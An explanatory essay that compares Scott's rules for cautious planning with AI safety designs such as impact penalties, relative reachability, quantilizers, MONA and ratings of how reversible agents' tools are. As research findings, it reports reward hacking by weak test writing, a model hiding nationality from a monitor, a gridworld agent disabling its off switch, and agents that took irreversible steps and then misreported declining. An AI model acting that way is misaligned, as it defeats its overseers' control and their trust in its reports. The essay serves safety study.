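# James C. Scott's rules for cautious planning and the design of conservative AI optimizers

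## What did Scott advise planners to do, and what would it mean for an AI?

James C. Scott (1936–2024) was an American political scientist at Yale University who studied peasants and the states that tried to manage them. In his best-known book, *Seeing Like a State* (1998), he tried to explain why so many large, well-intentioned schemes of the twentieth century ended badly. His examples included Soviet collective farms, the forced resettlement of Tanzanian farmers into planned villages, and Brazil's new capital, Brasília. He gave planners four rules of thumb: take small steps, favor reversibility, plan on surprises, and plan on human inventiveness.

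AI safety researchers have made proposals that resemble Scott's rules. Some penalize a system for side effects. Others protect future options, limit how hard the system searches for the best action, or have it defer to human decisions. The resemblance may mean little, because Scott wrote for officials who knew less than they thought, whereas an AI can do harm even when it accurately predicts the results of its actions. The reason for each rule therefore needs to be examined before the rule is applied to an AI.

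### Scientific forestry and high modernism

Scott opens with the forests of Prussia and Saxony in the late eighteenth century, where officials feared a wood shortage and wanted predictable revenue. They had been dividing each forest into as many plots as there were years in the growth cycle and cutting one plot a year, assuming that every plot yielded the same. This gave poor results. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann, an early forest scientist, sent assistants walking abreast through a sample plot with boxes of nails in five colors, one for each size of tree. They put a nail of the matching color in every tree, and Beckmann counted the trees by subtracting the nails left over from the number they had started with. Mathematicians then calculated how much saleable wood a standard tree (the *Normalbaum*) contained, and foresters compiled tables to estimate the timber and revenue of a whole forest.

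The officials had so far only measured the forest, but now they remade it to fit their tables. They cleared the underbrush, cut the number of species (often to one), and planted trees of a single age in straight rows. Norway spruce became the usual choice. The results were superb in the short run, which could span decades because one rotation of trees might take eighty years. Foresters in France, the United States and British India adopted the German method.

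Problems appeared with the second planting. Scott quotes an estimate that pure spruce lost 20 to 30 percent of its production over two or three generations. The first spruces had apparently lived off soil that the old mixed forest had built up. Without litter and dead wood, the soil grew thinner. Storms could flatten whole stands of same-age trees, and pests that specialized in spruce multiplied. Foresters then tried to replace some of what they had removed. They hung nesting boxes in place of hollow trees and introduced ant colonies, which schoolchildren tended.

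The story involves two losses with different causes. Peasants lost the grazing, food, medicines, and leaves for fodder and thatch that the old mixed forest had provided. This could happen without anyone miscalculating, because the revenue tables had no entry for any of those things. The foresters did count timber growth, but they failed to foresee that it would fall. Scott doesn't separate the two losses, which does little harm to his argument about states, but for AI it will matter a good deal which of them a given remedy addresses.

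*High modernism* is Scott's name for the confidence that experts can redesign society or nature from above by scientific plan. He distinguishes it from science, because its believers borrowed science's prestige without its skepticism. He thinks it is fairly harmless by itself, and can even spur reform where planners have to negotiate with organized citizens. He argues that a full disaster requires four things together: a state that has simplified society enough to see and manipulate it, a high-modernist ideology, an authoritarian government willing to use force, and a population too weak to resist. He insists that he is not against the state or planning as such.

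Above all, the planners left out *mētis*, a Greek word that Scott uses for practical knowledge gained by experience in a particular place or trade. His simplest example is the work-to-rule strike, in which workers nearly halt production by doing exactly what the rules prescribe. A better one comes from two East German factories before 1989. Each depended on two employees of modest rank. One improvised repairs to keep old machinery running, and the other drove around the country bartering for spare parts. Neither job appeared in the official organization chart. To the extent that the formal plan worked, it relied on skills that the planners could not create or command.

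Scott's diagnosis, in short, is that the planners thought themselves "far smarter and farseeing" than they were and thought their subjects far more stupid and incompetent than the subjects were.

### The four rules

The rules follow from an argument about ignorance. Planners could often guess the immediate consequences of a move, Scott says, but nobody could work out the second- and third-order consequences or how they would interact. The models left out droughts, wars, interest rates and oil embargoes. Because the first intervention was so large, the planners could not correct many of their mistakes. As a rare example of better practice, Scott mentions a leaflet in which Yale's health clinic based its advice on what it did not know. Scientists had recently discovered many new essential elements of nutrition and would presumably discover more, so the clinic recommended as varied a diet as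 possible.

**Take small steps.** Scott tells planners to presume that they cannot know the consequences of their interventions in advance, which he calls a "postulate of ignorance". He therefore advises them to take a small step, stand back, observe, and only then plan the next one. He borrows an image from the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, in which a mouse dropped down a thousand-yard mineshaft gets a slight shock and walks away, but the same fall kills a rat, breaks a man and makes a horse splash. The image illustrates only the size of the steps, not the pause to observe between them.

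**Favor reversibility.** Planners should prefer interventions that they can easily undo if these turn out to be mistakes. Scott asks for particular care with ecosystems, because people know so little about how the parts interact, and he quotes the ecologist Aldo Leopold: "The first rule of intelligent tinkering is to keep all the parts." The German foresters had thrown parts away, and the nesting boxes were a poor substitute. (A footnote lets planners waive the rule when catastrophe seems imminent.)

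**Plan on surprises.** Scott advises planners to choose the plan that leaves the most room for the unforeseen. He suggests preparing land so that it can grow any of several crops, designing houses that can accommodate changes in the family, and picking a factory site and machinery that would allow new products later. This is different from reversibility, since a field that is ready for wheat, beans or potatoes is well prepared for surprises even if nobody can turn it back into forest.

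**Plan on human inventiveness.** Planners should expect newcomers to a project to have knowledge, or gain it on the job, that lets them improve the original plan. This rule addresses the second half of Scott's diagnosis, that planners had a low opinion of everyone else. He expands on it in a closing case for "mētis-friendly" institutions, which the people inside them can keep reshaping. Common law is one example, because judges keep adapting its broad principles to new circumstances. The Vietnam Veterans Memorial in Washington is another, because visitors complete its meaning by making rubbings of the names and leaving letters, shoes and poker hands. Scott would ask of any institution how far it promises to enhance the skills, knowledge and responsibility of those who take part in it.

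Scott offers his rules as rules of thumb that might make development planning "less prone to disaster", and they should not be read as a worked-out theory. They fill less than a page (page 345, according to *Take small steps*, a Working Library reading note that reprints them), and Scott adds that reforming development practice point by point is hardly his main goal. He does not define a small step or explain what to do when two rules conflict. He also grants that fixed routines can be perfectly adequate where a purpose is narrow, simple and unchanging. His evidence for the rules is a set of failures he selected himself.

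### What an optimizer is

The AI designs that resemble these rules come with a vocabulary of their own, and a household robot is enough to introduce it.

Suppose a family buys a robot to clean the living room. Its makers cannot write down everything the family cares about, so they give it a score to raise, called its *reward*. It gains 100 points for a floor with no visible dust and loses one point for each minute of work. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) describes the reward signal as defining which events are good and which are bad for the agent. The robot's score is a *proxy objective*, a measurable goal that only approximates what people want. The family also wants the robot to leave the furniture and homework intact and the cat calm. The robot's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each situation, such as returning to the dock when the battery runs low.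 *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes the division between reward and policy as one between *what* to achieve and *how* to achieve it.

An *optimizer* is a system that searches among possible actions for those that score highest on an objective. This definition adapts one from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). In that paper's usage, the procedure that trains a neural network is an optimizer, but the trained network may or may not be one. A cleaning robot that compares a thousand routes and takes the best-scoring one is an optimizer, while a robot that bounces off the walls at random is not, even if it gets the floor clean.

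Now suppose there is a vase on the floor. One route goes around it, takes 12 minutes and scores 88. Another goes straight across, smashes the vase, takes 10 minutes and scores 90. The optimizer takes the second route because the score doesn't include the vase, just as the foresters' tables didn't include fodder and thatch. This can happen even if the optimizer is working as designed and its model of the room is flawless. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues more generally that reducing complex requirements to a simple measure of value inevitably leaves out many unstated constraints.

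The makers could add the vase to the score, but they would also have to add the cat, the homework, and whatever the family buys next week. A more general remedy is an *impact penalty*, which subtracts points in proportion to how far an action makes events depart from a *baseline*. The baseline is often what would happen if the robot did nothing. This differs slightly from the room at the start, since the flowers in the vase would have wilted anyway.

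Suppose that removing the dust counts as one unit of departure, that breaking the vase counts as another, and that each unit subtracts λ points from the score. The careful route now scores 88 − λ and the careless one 90 − 2λ, so the careful route wins when λ is greater than 2. If λ is greater than 88, both routes score below zero and the robot does best to stay in its dock. Between those values, it cleans the floor and spares the vase without anyone having to think of vases in particular. However, someone still has to decide what counts as a unit, which is a large part of the difficulty.

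### Pairing the rules with AI designs

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) surveys research on how to design a system that avoids unwanted behavior even when its objective does not match its designers' intentions. Research of this kind has a counterpart to each of Scott's rules.

| Scott's rule | His reason for it | Closest AI design | How the design works |
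|---|---|---|---|
| Take small steps | Nobody can know the consequences in advance | Impact penalty | Subtracts reward in proportion to the departure from a baseline |
| Favor reversibility | Some interventions will turn out to be mistakes | Reachability penalty | Subtracts reward when an action puts situations out of reach that the AI could otherwise have brought about |
| Plan on surprises | Events outside the plan will upset it | Preservation of future options | Subtracts reward when an action changes how well the AI could pursue a range of other goals |
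| Plan on human inventiveness | Later participants will be able to improve the design | Deference | The AI treats what people want as partly unknown, and accepts their decisions, including correction and shutdown |

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) states the small-steps idea most plainly. It proposes describing the world by a huge number of varied, well-chosen quantities and counting an action as low-impact if it hardly changes them. It also warns that such an AI might do nothing useful, like the robot that stays in its dock. The closest match for reversibility is *relative reachability*, a penalty that Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018.

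Two different designs could correspond to Scott's rule "plan on surprises". One is *attainable utility preservation*, the option-preserving penalty in the table, which Alexander Turner developed with colleagues before writing his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The other is the idealized agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), which assumes the worst about unfamiliar possibilities and so avoids causing any event of an unprecedented kind, with a probability as high as its designers choose. The second is a weaker match because Scott wanted plans that could cope with surprises from outside, whereas this agent avoids causing new kinds of events itself. Having land that can take three crops prepares a farmer for a drought, but never doing anything new may not make an agent any better prepared for one.

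The clearest formal version of deference is the *assistance game*. The technical survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes it as a game in which a person and a machine are partners. The machine's goal is to raise the person's reward, but it isn't given the reward function and has to infer what the person wants from their behavior. If the machine is unsure whether something is a good idea, it can proceed cautiously and ask.

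The table omits an important family of designs, *mild optimization*, which stops short of finding the highest-scoring action. The best-known example is the *quantilizer*, an agent that picks at random from the best-scoring fraction *q* of a trusted distribution of actions. For the cleaning robot, the distribution might be a thousand routes that careful human cleaners would take. With *q* at 0.1, the robot would choose at random among the best hundred. It would probably not smash a vase, because few careful cleaners do. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A random pick is very likely safe, but someone who searched the heap as hard as possible for some extreme quality might end up with the rotten one.

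Mild optimization, which means pursuing a goal less hard, is not among Scott's four rules for planners, but it is close to his diagnosis of what goes wrong with a single metric. He calls a single measure such as profit "an invaluable tool" as long as its users understand what it cannot show, and he thinks problems arise only when it dominates. The foresters could count timber harmlessly, but they did damage when they began removing everything that interfered with the count. Mild optimization likewise keeps the metric but reduces how much it determines what happens.

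Other writers have applied Scott's work to AI, though for different purposes. The closest work is *Culture in the Code*, in which the anthropologist Sonja Schmer-Galunder (2026) retells the forestry case and argues that optimizing a complex system around reductive metrics destroys the conditions that sustain it. Her remedies are largely political, such as returning the authority to interpret values to the communities concerned. Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, uses mētis to identify digital tasks that resist automation. He also discusses irreversibility and *option value*, the extra worth of a choice that leaves later choices open until more is known, but he takes these ideas from economists rather than from Scott's rules. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws on Scott's critique of the state to argue for spreading decisions about AI across many centers, and Programmable Mutter's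 *High Modernism made our world* likens Facebook's ambitions to state planning. No known earlier work pairs the four rules with AI designs, so the comparison made here has no established literature to support it.

### Three tests for a sound parallel

Almost any two pieces of cautious advice sound alike, so a parallel between one of Scott's rules and an AI design should have to pass some tests.

**The reason behind the rule must hold for an AI.** Scott advises small steps mostly because planners don't know what the consequences of their actions will be. The robot that smashes the vase can predict the crash to the millisecond, but it has the wrong objective. The German forest shows the same difference. Better foresight might have saved the timber yields, but not the peasants' fodder, which the officials were not trying to save. Scott's rule therefore carries over to an AI with poor foresight,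 but applying it to an AI with excellent foresight and a poor objective requires a different reason. There may well be one, because the people who write the objective don't know what they have left out. But it does not automatically follow from the designers' ignorance that the machine should take small steps.

**The conditions each rule relies on must be present.** "Stand back, observe" requires an observer, enough time, and effects that appear before the next step. In Scott's leading case, the harm would have appeared too late. A forester who planted one small stand of spruce and watched it for eighty years would have seen a triumph, and would sensibly have planted more. An AI may instead act too quickly for people to intervene. *What are you optimizing for?*, published by ACCU, an association of programmers, quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener's warning that if people cannot intervene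 before a machine has completed its action, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire. "Plan on human inventiveness" requires people who understand the work well enough to improve the design and who have the standing to change it.

**The rule must still work when a strong optimizer is subject to it.** A human planner who receives a rule of thumb usually has some idea of its purpose. People do exploit the letter of a rule. In a story retold in *Reinforcement Learning*, officials offered a reward for every cobra head, and people began breeding cobras. But a planner's colleagues can recognize a dodge and object. Once designers turn the rule into a term in an optimizer's score, the search covers every available action that satisfies the term, including those that defeat its purpose. According to *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to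 be Cooperative* (2026), measurable proxies diverge from the goals behind them when a system optimizes for them. A measure of caution is also a proxy. Suppose the cleaning robot's makers measure its impact by comparing photographs of the room taken from the doorway. A route that breaks the vase and leaves the largest piece facing the camera could then outscore the careful route. A weak search would probably never find that route, so a penalty's success on a weak optimizer is little evidence of how well it would work on a strong one.

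## Can an AI be held to small steps?

Impact penalties, the AI design closest to Scott's small steps, mostly share one form, which Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write as:

reward = specified reward − λ × (distance from the baseline)

Designers have to choose the baseline, the way to measure distance from it, and λ, the price of each unit.

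A penalty on irreversible acts is more flexible than a ban. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares a robot that breaks a vase while crossing a room with one that breaks eggs to make an omelette. Both acts are irreversible, so a ban would rule out the omelette too. A penalty can be large enough to stop the robot from breaking the vase and still leave the omelette worth making.

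Choosing a good penalty weight, λ, is hard. Designers often start with a high λ, at which the AI does nothing, and lower it until the AI becomes useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that the range of good values can be so narrow that one reduction takes the AI straight from inactivity to unsafe behavior. A change that the distance measure counts as small may also be harmful. In their example, an AI running a chemical plant is penalized for every kilogram of waste, so it may prefer a reaction that releases a little poison to one that releases a lot of oxygen.

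### Small compared with what?

The obvious baseline is the *starting state*, the world as it was when the AI began. This works if only the AI changes the world. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a gridworld, a simulated world made of a few squares, where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a customer. The AI's only task is to reach another square. But once the customer eats the sushi, the world can never return to its starting state, so an AI penalized for the difference has a reason to take the sushi off the belt. The AI did this with two of the three distance measures, while an AI with no penalty mostly left the sushi alone.

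The *inaction baseline* is what would have happened if the AI had never done anything. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the AI no longer loses points for the meal. In another gridworld from Krakovna and colleagues, however, the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the AI earns 50 points for taking it off. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as a departure. If the AI loses one point for every moment the vase stays safe, it scores best by lifting the vase off, collecting the 50 points, and putting the vase back on the belt. Researchers call this *offsetting*. The penalty was meant to prevent damage, but five of the eight versions that Krakovna and colleagues tried with this baseline produced offsetting, while an AI without a penalty nearly always kept the vase safe.

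The *stepwise inaction baseline* is what would have happened if the AI had done nothing at its latest step only. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it off, so the AI has no further penalty to avoid. The penalty applies to each change once, when the AI makes the change. Every version of the penalty that used this baseline did well with both the sushi and the vase.

Checking only the moment after each action can miss delayed effects. If the AI puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still whole a moment later, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the new baseline. Designers therefore simulate two futures, one in which the AI takes the action and then does nothing, and one in which it does nothing from the start.

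That repair creates a new problem, which Lindner and colleagues illustrate with an AI that goes out shopping. It opens the front door, and the wind will knock over and break a vase if the door stays open. The AI receives the penalty for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, because the simulation assumes that it will do nothing more. Closing the door would save the vase but wouldn't cancel the penalty, so the AI has no reason to close it. Under the ordinary inaction baseline, it would have a reason to close the door.

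So people want an AI to undo some of its effects and leave others alone. The open door is a by-product of the errand, whereas the intact vase on the belt was the purpose of the task. To tell them apart, the AI would have to know what the task is for, and the reward only marks its completion. Lindner and colleagues suggest drawing a causal graph and forbidding the AI to tamper with anything that follows from reaching its goal. This wouldn't cover tasks that have no definite end, and they call offsetting an unsolved problem. (Both inaction baselines also presume that doing nothing is safe, which is false for an AI at the wheel of a moving car.)

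### When every step looks large

In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow until they affect everything. A robot that crosses a street stirs the air, and weeks later the weather differs from what it would have been. If the penalty compares the two worlds in detail, every action counts as an enormous change. A high λ then keeps the robot at home, but if λ is low enough for it to move, the penalty may no longer distinguish a hurricane from a change in which day it rains. Lindner and colleagues point out that the problem gets worse as the AI gets better at predicting, since a better physics model lets it trace more of these differences.

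An impact penalty fits awkwardly with Scott's postulate of ignorance, because the consequences of a step must be predicted before its size can be measured. In the gridworlds, Krakovna and colleagues supplied a perfect model of what would happen if the AI did nothing. An AI with poor foresight would need Scott's rule most and would also be the worst at measuring its own steps.

One remedy is to describe the world more coarsely, for instance by total sales instead of each customer's purchases, but some chaotic effects are large enough to show up anyway. Lindner and colleagues prefer an idea from *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*: comparing probabilities instead of two particular futures. The robot's walk may change which day it rains, but it leaves the chance of rain on any given day about the same. A machine that causes hurricanes also changes the chance of a hurricane. As of 2021, Lindner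 and colleagues knew of no one who had built a working penalty this way.

### How small steps add up

Suppose that measurement is no problem, and that an AI managing a forest may fell up to 1% of the standing trees at each step. If it fells the full 1% every time, it never breaks the rule, but only 0.99ⁿ of the forest remains after *n* steps. That is about 50% after 69 steps, 37% after 100, and 5% after 300.

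The stepwise baseline has this weakness because it treats the shrunken forest as the new normal after each step. A penalty works better than a limit alone, since it applies to every tree and adds up. But the AI will keep felling trees if the reward for each one exceeds the penalty, and a flat penalty per tree is no higher for the last stand than for the first, although people would miss the last one far more. The ordinary inaction baseline would register the whole loss, but it would also bring back offsetting. Designers could instead put a fixed limit on total change since the start, but someone would then have to decide when to reset it.

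Scott's rule of pausing to observe is a simpler protection, since anyone who looked at this forest after thirty steps would notice that a quarter of it was gone. An impact penalty includes no such pause, but two other designs come closer to having one.

### Approval at every step

The first is a training method from Google DeepMind called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed it to counter *reward hacking*, in which an AI earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. They were most concerned about hacks that take several steps, because the early steps can look harmless.

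Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an AI to maximize the sum of its present and future rewards. An early step that is useless in itself therefore gets reinforced if it makes later rewards easier to obtain. MONA removes the later rewards from the calculation. At each step, the AI learns to maximize only

immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The AI can still learn long plans, but only plans in which the overseer can see the point of each step.

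Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods on three tasks. In one, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote tests for a computer program and then a program to pass them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as several with the same answer, and then a program that always gave that answer. Its programs did well on its own tests but badly on better tests that the researchers had withheld. The MONA model, which received the same ratings, scored lower on its own tests but wrote better programs.

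The second task was to judge loan applications without regard to nationality. The model first rewrote each application to leave out nationality, then made its decision from the rewritten text. The researchers had invented the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time and cash flow only 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model learned to convey nationality through tone. Its summary for an English applicant was more negative than the one for a Welsh applicant with identical finances, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never caught it. The MONA model did about as well as possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality on the form did not change its decisions.

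In the third task, a gridworld, the AI had to push one block into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected the block. An AI with a long planning horizon pushed a block in front of the camera and then scored twice. Using the team's released data, Heath (2026) reports in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* that an ordinarily trained neural network cheated in 91.5% of games, while a MONA-trained network cheated in none.

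Those MONA results relied on a flawless overseer. Heath replaced it with simple classifiers trained to recognize good and bad play. His best run had no cheating either, but the AI did what he intended in only 11.9% of games, compared with 99.9% with the flawless overseer. He trained it for about 1,500 steps, while the original runs took about a million. Heath points out that an AI that can barely push a block has had little chance to learn to cheat, so his result is weak evidence of how MONA would perform with a realistic overseer.

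MONA takes small steps and has a person review each one, but it differs from Scott's approach in what that person may use to judge them. The overseer must approve each step based on a forecast of its effects. They can look at the current situation before judging the next step, but must not reward an earlier step for how it turned out. When Farquhar and colleagues let a frozen copy of the model finish the loan task and based approval on the result, the coded references to nationality came back. MONA therefore depends on an overseer with some foresight, whereas Scott's planner acts first and learns from the outcome because he can't foresee it.

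The reason to hold an AI to small steps is therefore that they keep it within plans that people understand. Unlike Scott's reason, this one applies even if the AI predicts perfectly.

It is unclear how much of the programming result is due to the small steps. Filan (2025), who interviewed David Lindner of the MONA team for a podcast, objected that trivial tests are still correct, so a grader that checks only correctness would give the model no reason to avoid them. Lindner replied that the grader, itself a language model, probably favored thorough tests as well, and that this was probably the main reason the MONA model didn't cheat. The team had not run the experiment with a grader that checked only correctness. Lindner thought the grader was a fair stand-in for a person who can't spot a trick but finds it odd. He also argued more broadly that an AI has fewer ways to fool people in one step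 than in ten, and that a long run of steps can end in situations that people don't understand at all.

Filan also raised with him an objection by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, that approval depends on the overseer's prediction of the future, which can be wrong. An overseer might approve the first paragraph of an AI's book because they expect a bestseller, when the finished book will turn out to be propaganda. Farquhar and colleagues accept part of this. By their analysis, a MONA agent loses the incentive to prepare future hacks but keeps an incentive to manipulate whoever approves its present step.

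An AI trained with MONA can also still cheat within a single step, for example by writing a program that merely lists the expected answers. And MONA gives up good ideas that people can't follow. In a 2016 game of Go, the program AlphaGo made a move that looked like a blunder to top players but proved to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. For these reasons, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose hacks people could still find and fix. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) still presented MONA as an alternative to strengthening the overseer, with the advantage that it works against hacks the overseer could never have detected.

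### Caution that follows from losses

Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, come much closer to Scott's postulate of ignorance. They assume almost nothing about how the world behaves, and let the AI's caution depend on what has gone wrong so far. If λ now stands for the level of caution, their rule is

next λ = λ + η × (loss − target)

The loss is a number from 0 (no harm) to 1, the target is the average loss the designers will accept, and η sets how quickly caution changes. With a target of 0.01 and η at 1, a loss of 1 raises caution by 0.99 and a harmless action lowers it by 0.01, so it takes 99 harmless actions to undo one such loss.

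To see why this controls the average, add up the changes. After *t* actions, caution has risen by η times the difference between the total loss and *t* × target. If losses kept running above the target, caution would therefore climb forever. Lekeufack and colleagues assume that it can't, because at some level λ_safe the AI becomes careful enough to bring the average loss down to the target within *K* actions. It follows that

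average loss ≤ target + [(λ_safe − λ_start)/η + *K*] / *t*

The last term is the extra loss allowed during learning. If caution starts at 0, a level of 5 would be safe, η is 0.1 and *K* is 1, the bracket equals 51. Over the first 1,000 actions, the guarantee therefore allows 51 full losses on top of the 10 that a 1% target permits. Those 51 add less to the average loss as the number of actions grows.

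The ten losses per thousand remain, and the formula counts them all equally. That is fine for one of the paper's simulations, in which a factory robot adjusts the speed of a conveyor belt so that it fumbles no more than 5% of the items. But equal treatment is inadequate if one of the ten losses is irrecoverable, because the rule raises caution only after a loss, when there may be nothing left to protect.

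Another of the simulations shows that a robot can meet a safety target on average and still fall short of it at particular moments. Lekeufack and colleagues steered a simulated robot through a recording of real pedestrians, aiming to keep it at least two meters from the nearest person on average. A robot that ignored people crossed in under nine seconds but collided with someone. One that always used maximum caution never arrived. With a large η, the adaptive robot crossed in about 16 seconds without a collision, at an average distance of 3.6 meters, but at one point it came within 1.3 meters of someone. With the smallest η they tried, its caution rose too slowly and it hit a pedestrian.

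Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, applied the idea to language-model agents and found violation rates close to the targets they had set.

### Steps too quick to watch

Scott's planner could assume he would be able to look around before taking the next step. An AI that acts ten times a second, each time removing 1% of what remains of something, will have removed 63% of it in ten seconds. If people check once an hour, the AI acts 36,000 times between checks. To keep the loss between checks to 1%, each action could remove no more than about 0.00003% of what remains, and few useful tasks consist of steps that small.

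Neither design solves the problem. The conformal rule can't raise caution until a person or a detector has registered a loss, so in the example the AI might act 36,000 times at the wrong setting. An automatic detector would be quicker, but it would catch only the harms that its makers had thought to look for. MONA gives people time because they approve steps during training. Farquhar and colleagues note that an overseer could even commission a research project before approving a step. After training, though, the AI acts at its own speed, possibly in situations that no overseer considered.

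It therefore makes more sense to measure a step by how much can change between human checks than by the size of each action. Designers could limit how much the AI may change before it has to wait for a person to check the results. This would lose much of the speed for which people use AI. It would also fail where harm appears as slowly as it did in the spruce plantations.

Farquhar and colleagues give two conditions for the size of a step in MONA. People must be able to evaluate the step accurately, and it must be safely smaller than any step that could do unacceptable harm by itself. For a system far more capable than people, they expect this to be "a strong constraint with uncertain size". Some actions can't be made smaller. A single command can delete a database or send a message to a million people, and the important question is then whether anyone can undo the effects.

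## Can an AI tell which actions can be undone?

The simplest test of whether an action is reversible is whether the AI could get back to the situation it started in. A ban on every action that fails this test would rule out ordinary tasks such as making an omelette.

A penalty avoids that problem, but one based on a yes-or-no test is crude. The robot receives the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred, because it can't restore the room in either case. If it can't avoid breaking one vase, it has no reason to spare the other ninety-nine.

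### Counting what an action puts out of reach

Krakovna and colleagues designed relative reachability to solve this problem. It measures how much an action reduces the AI's ability to reach all the states it might have reached. The calculation starts with a score for each pair of states:

reachability of *y* from *x* = γᴺ

Here *N* is the number of steps the AI would need to get from *x* to *y* by the quickest route, and γ is either 1 or slightly less. If γ is 0.99, a state ten steps away scores 0.90 and a state a hundred steps away scores 0.37. A state that the AI can never reach scores 0. The penalty is then proportional to

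average over all states *s* of max(reachability of *s* from the baseline − reachability of *s* from the present state, 0)

The "max" means that only losses count, so a state that has become easier to reach doesn't make up for one that has become harder to reach.

Suppose a robot is in a room of 5 × 5 squares with a crate in the middle, which it can push but not pull. It has to clear the nine central squares for a rug. We set γ to 1, so that only whether a state can be reached matters, and count only the crate's positions. If the robot does nothing, it could still push the crate to any of the 25 squares. Once the crate touches a wall, the robot can't get behind it to push it back out, so the crate can only slide along that wall, and if it reaches a corner it can't be moved again.

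| Where the crate ends up | Squares the robot could still push it to | Yes-or-no penalty | Relative reachability penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Against a wall | 5 | 1 | 20/25 = 0.80 |
| In a corner | 1 | 1 | 24/25 = 0.96 |

Suppose the robot earns 60 points for leaving the crate against a wall and 65 for leaving it in the corner, which looks tidier, and that the penalty weight λ is 50. Under the yes-or-no penalty, the wall scores 60 − 50 = 10 and the corner 65 − 50 = 15, so the robot wedges the crate into the corner. Under relative reachability, the wall scores 60 − 40 = 20 and the corner 65 − 48 = 17, so the robot leaves the crate against the wall, where it can still slide. A ban would have kept the crate in the middle of the room, leaving no space for the rug.

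Krakovna and colleagues ran a similar test in a gridworld where a box blocked the robot's way. The short route pushed the box into a corner, and a slightly longer one pushed it aside. After the longer route, the robot could push the box back but ended up on the wrong side of it, so neither route let the robot return to its exact starting state. The robot took the short route under the yes-or-no penalty, whichever baseline the researchers used, and the longer route under relative reachability.

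In another of their tests, the robot could disable an off switch that would otherwise stop it before it reached its goal. When the researchers compared its actions with doing nothing, the versions of relative reachability that penalized only losses let it disable the switch, presumably because a robot that keeps running can reach more states. Penalizing gains as well prevented this, but it also discourages changes for the better.

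The exact calculation is also impractical outside small simulations, because it compares every state with every other. A house containing twenty things that can each be in two positions has about a million states, and so about a trillion pairs. Krakovna and colleagues suggested using a sample of representative states. They also pointed out that people care about some states much more than others, and that the formula ignores what is lost in getting back to a state. If the robot could restore a room in one step by burning the family's savings, relative reachability would treat the room as easy to restore.

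Scott favored reversibility because some interventions will turn out to be mistakes. This reason applies to AI better than his reason for small steps does, because it holds whether the mistake is in the AI's forecast or in the objective its designers wrote. But the relative reachability penalty measures what the *AI* could restore. If the objective is wrong, the AI won't score the result as a mistake, so it will have no reason to restore anything. People therefore need to be able to undo the action themselves, and the penalty doesn't measure whether they can.

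### Plans that can stop halfway

Even if people notice a mistake early and stop the AI, the half-finished job may be worse than either the original state or the completed one. In one thought experiment, an AI paints a car pink by building tiny self-copying machines. Switching off the AI would leave the machines running. In an *abortable* plan, the AI would build the machines so that a single instruction, given at any time, makes all of them and their copies destroy themselves.

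Engineers follow the same principle when they move a company's records to a new computer. They copy the records, check the copy, switch the users over and then delete the originals. Until the deletion, anyone with access can cancel the move by switching the users back. Leaving the irreversible step until last gives people the most time to find a reason not to take it.

Software agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by operating other programs, don't always order their steps this way. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether language-model agents hold back when they should, gives the example of a traveler who asks an agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. The agent should check that it can make the new booking before it cancels the old one, or the traveler may end up with no flight. In the tests, some agents took the irreversible step first and then claimed to have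 declined the task. An agent's ability to hold back was largely unrelated to its skill at completing tasks, so making models more capable may not be enough to solve the problem.

### Rating the tools that agents use

Nobody can compute relative reachability for an agent with access to email, a bank account and a company's files. A more practical approach is to rate each tool in advance by how reversible its effects are. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) did this in *Can You Undo It?* for 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI systems to other software.

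| Class | What it means | Tools | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The tool changes nothing outside the agent | 333 | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | The agent can put back the exact earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | 31 | Act, then notify someone |
| R2, compensable | A further action leads to an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | 18 | Ask, or stay within a budget approved in advance |
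| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | 39 | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | 115 | Never act alone |

Most of the tools only read information. Of the 203 that change something, 115, or 57%, are in the least reversible class. A tool that the system doesn't recognize also counts as irreversible unless a trusted source has described it. (Whether people could cope with all the resulting approval requests is a separate problem.)

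These ratings are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi prepared with help from AI. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed in batches. Two had too little documentation to rate. Of the other 148, only 75 kept their draft rating, while 67 moved to a less reversible class and six to a more reversible one. Ratings of "restorable" changed most often. The sample included all 31 tools with that draft rating, and only one kept it.

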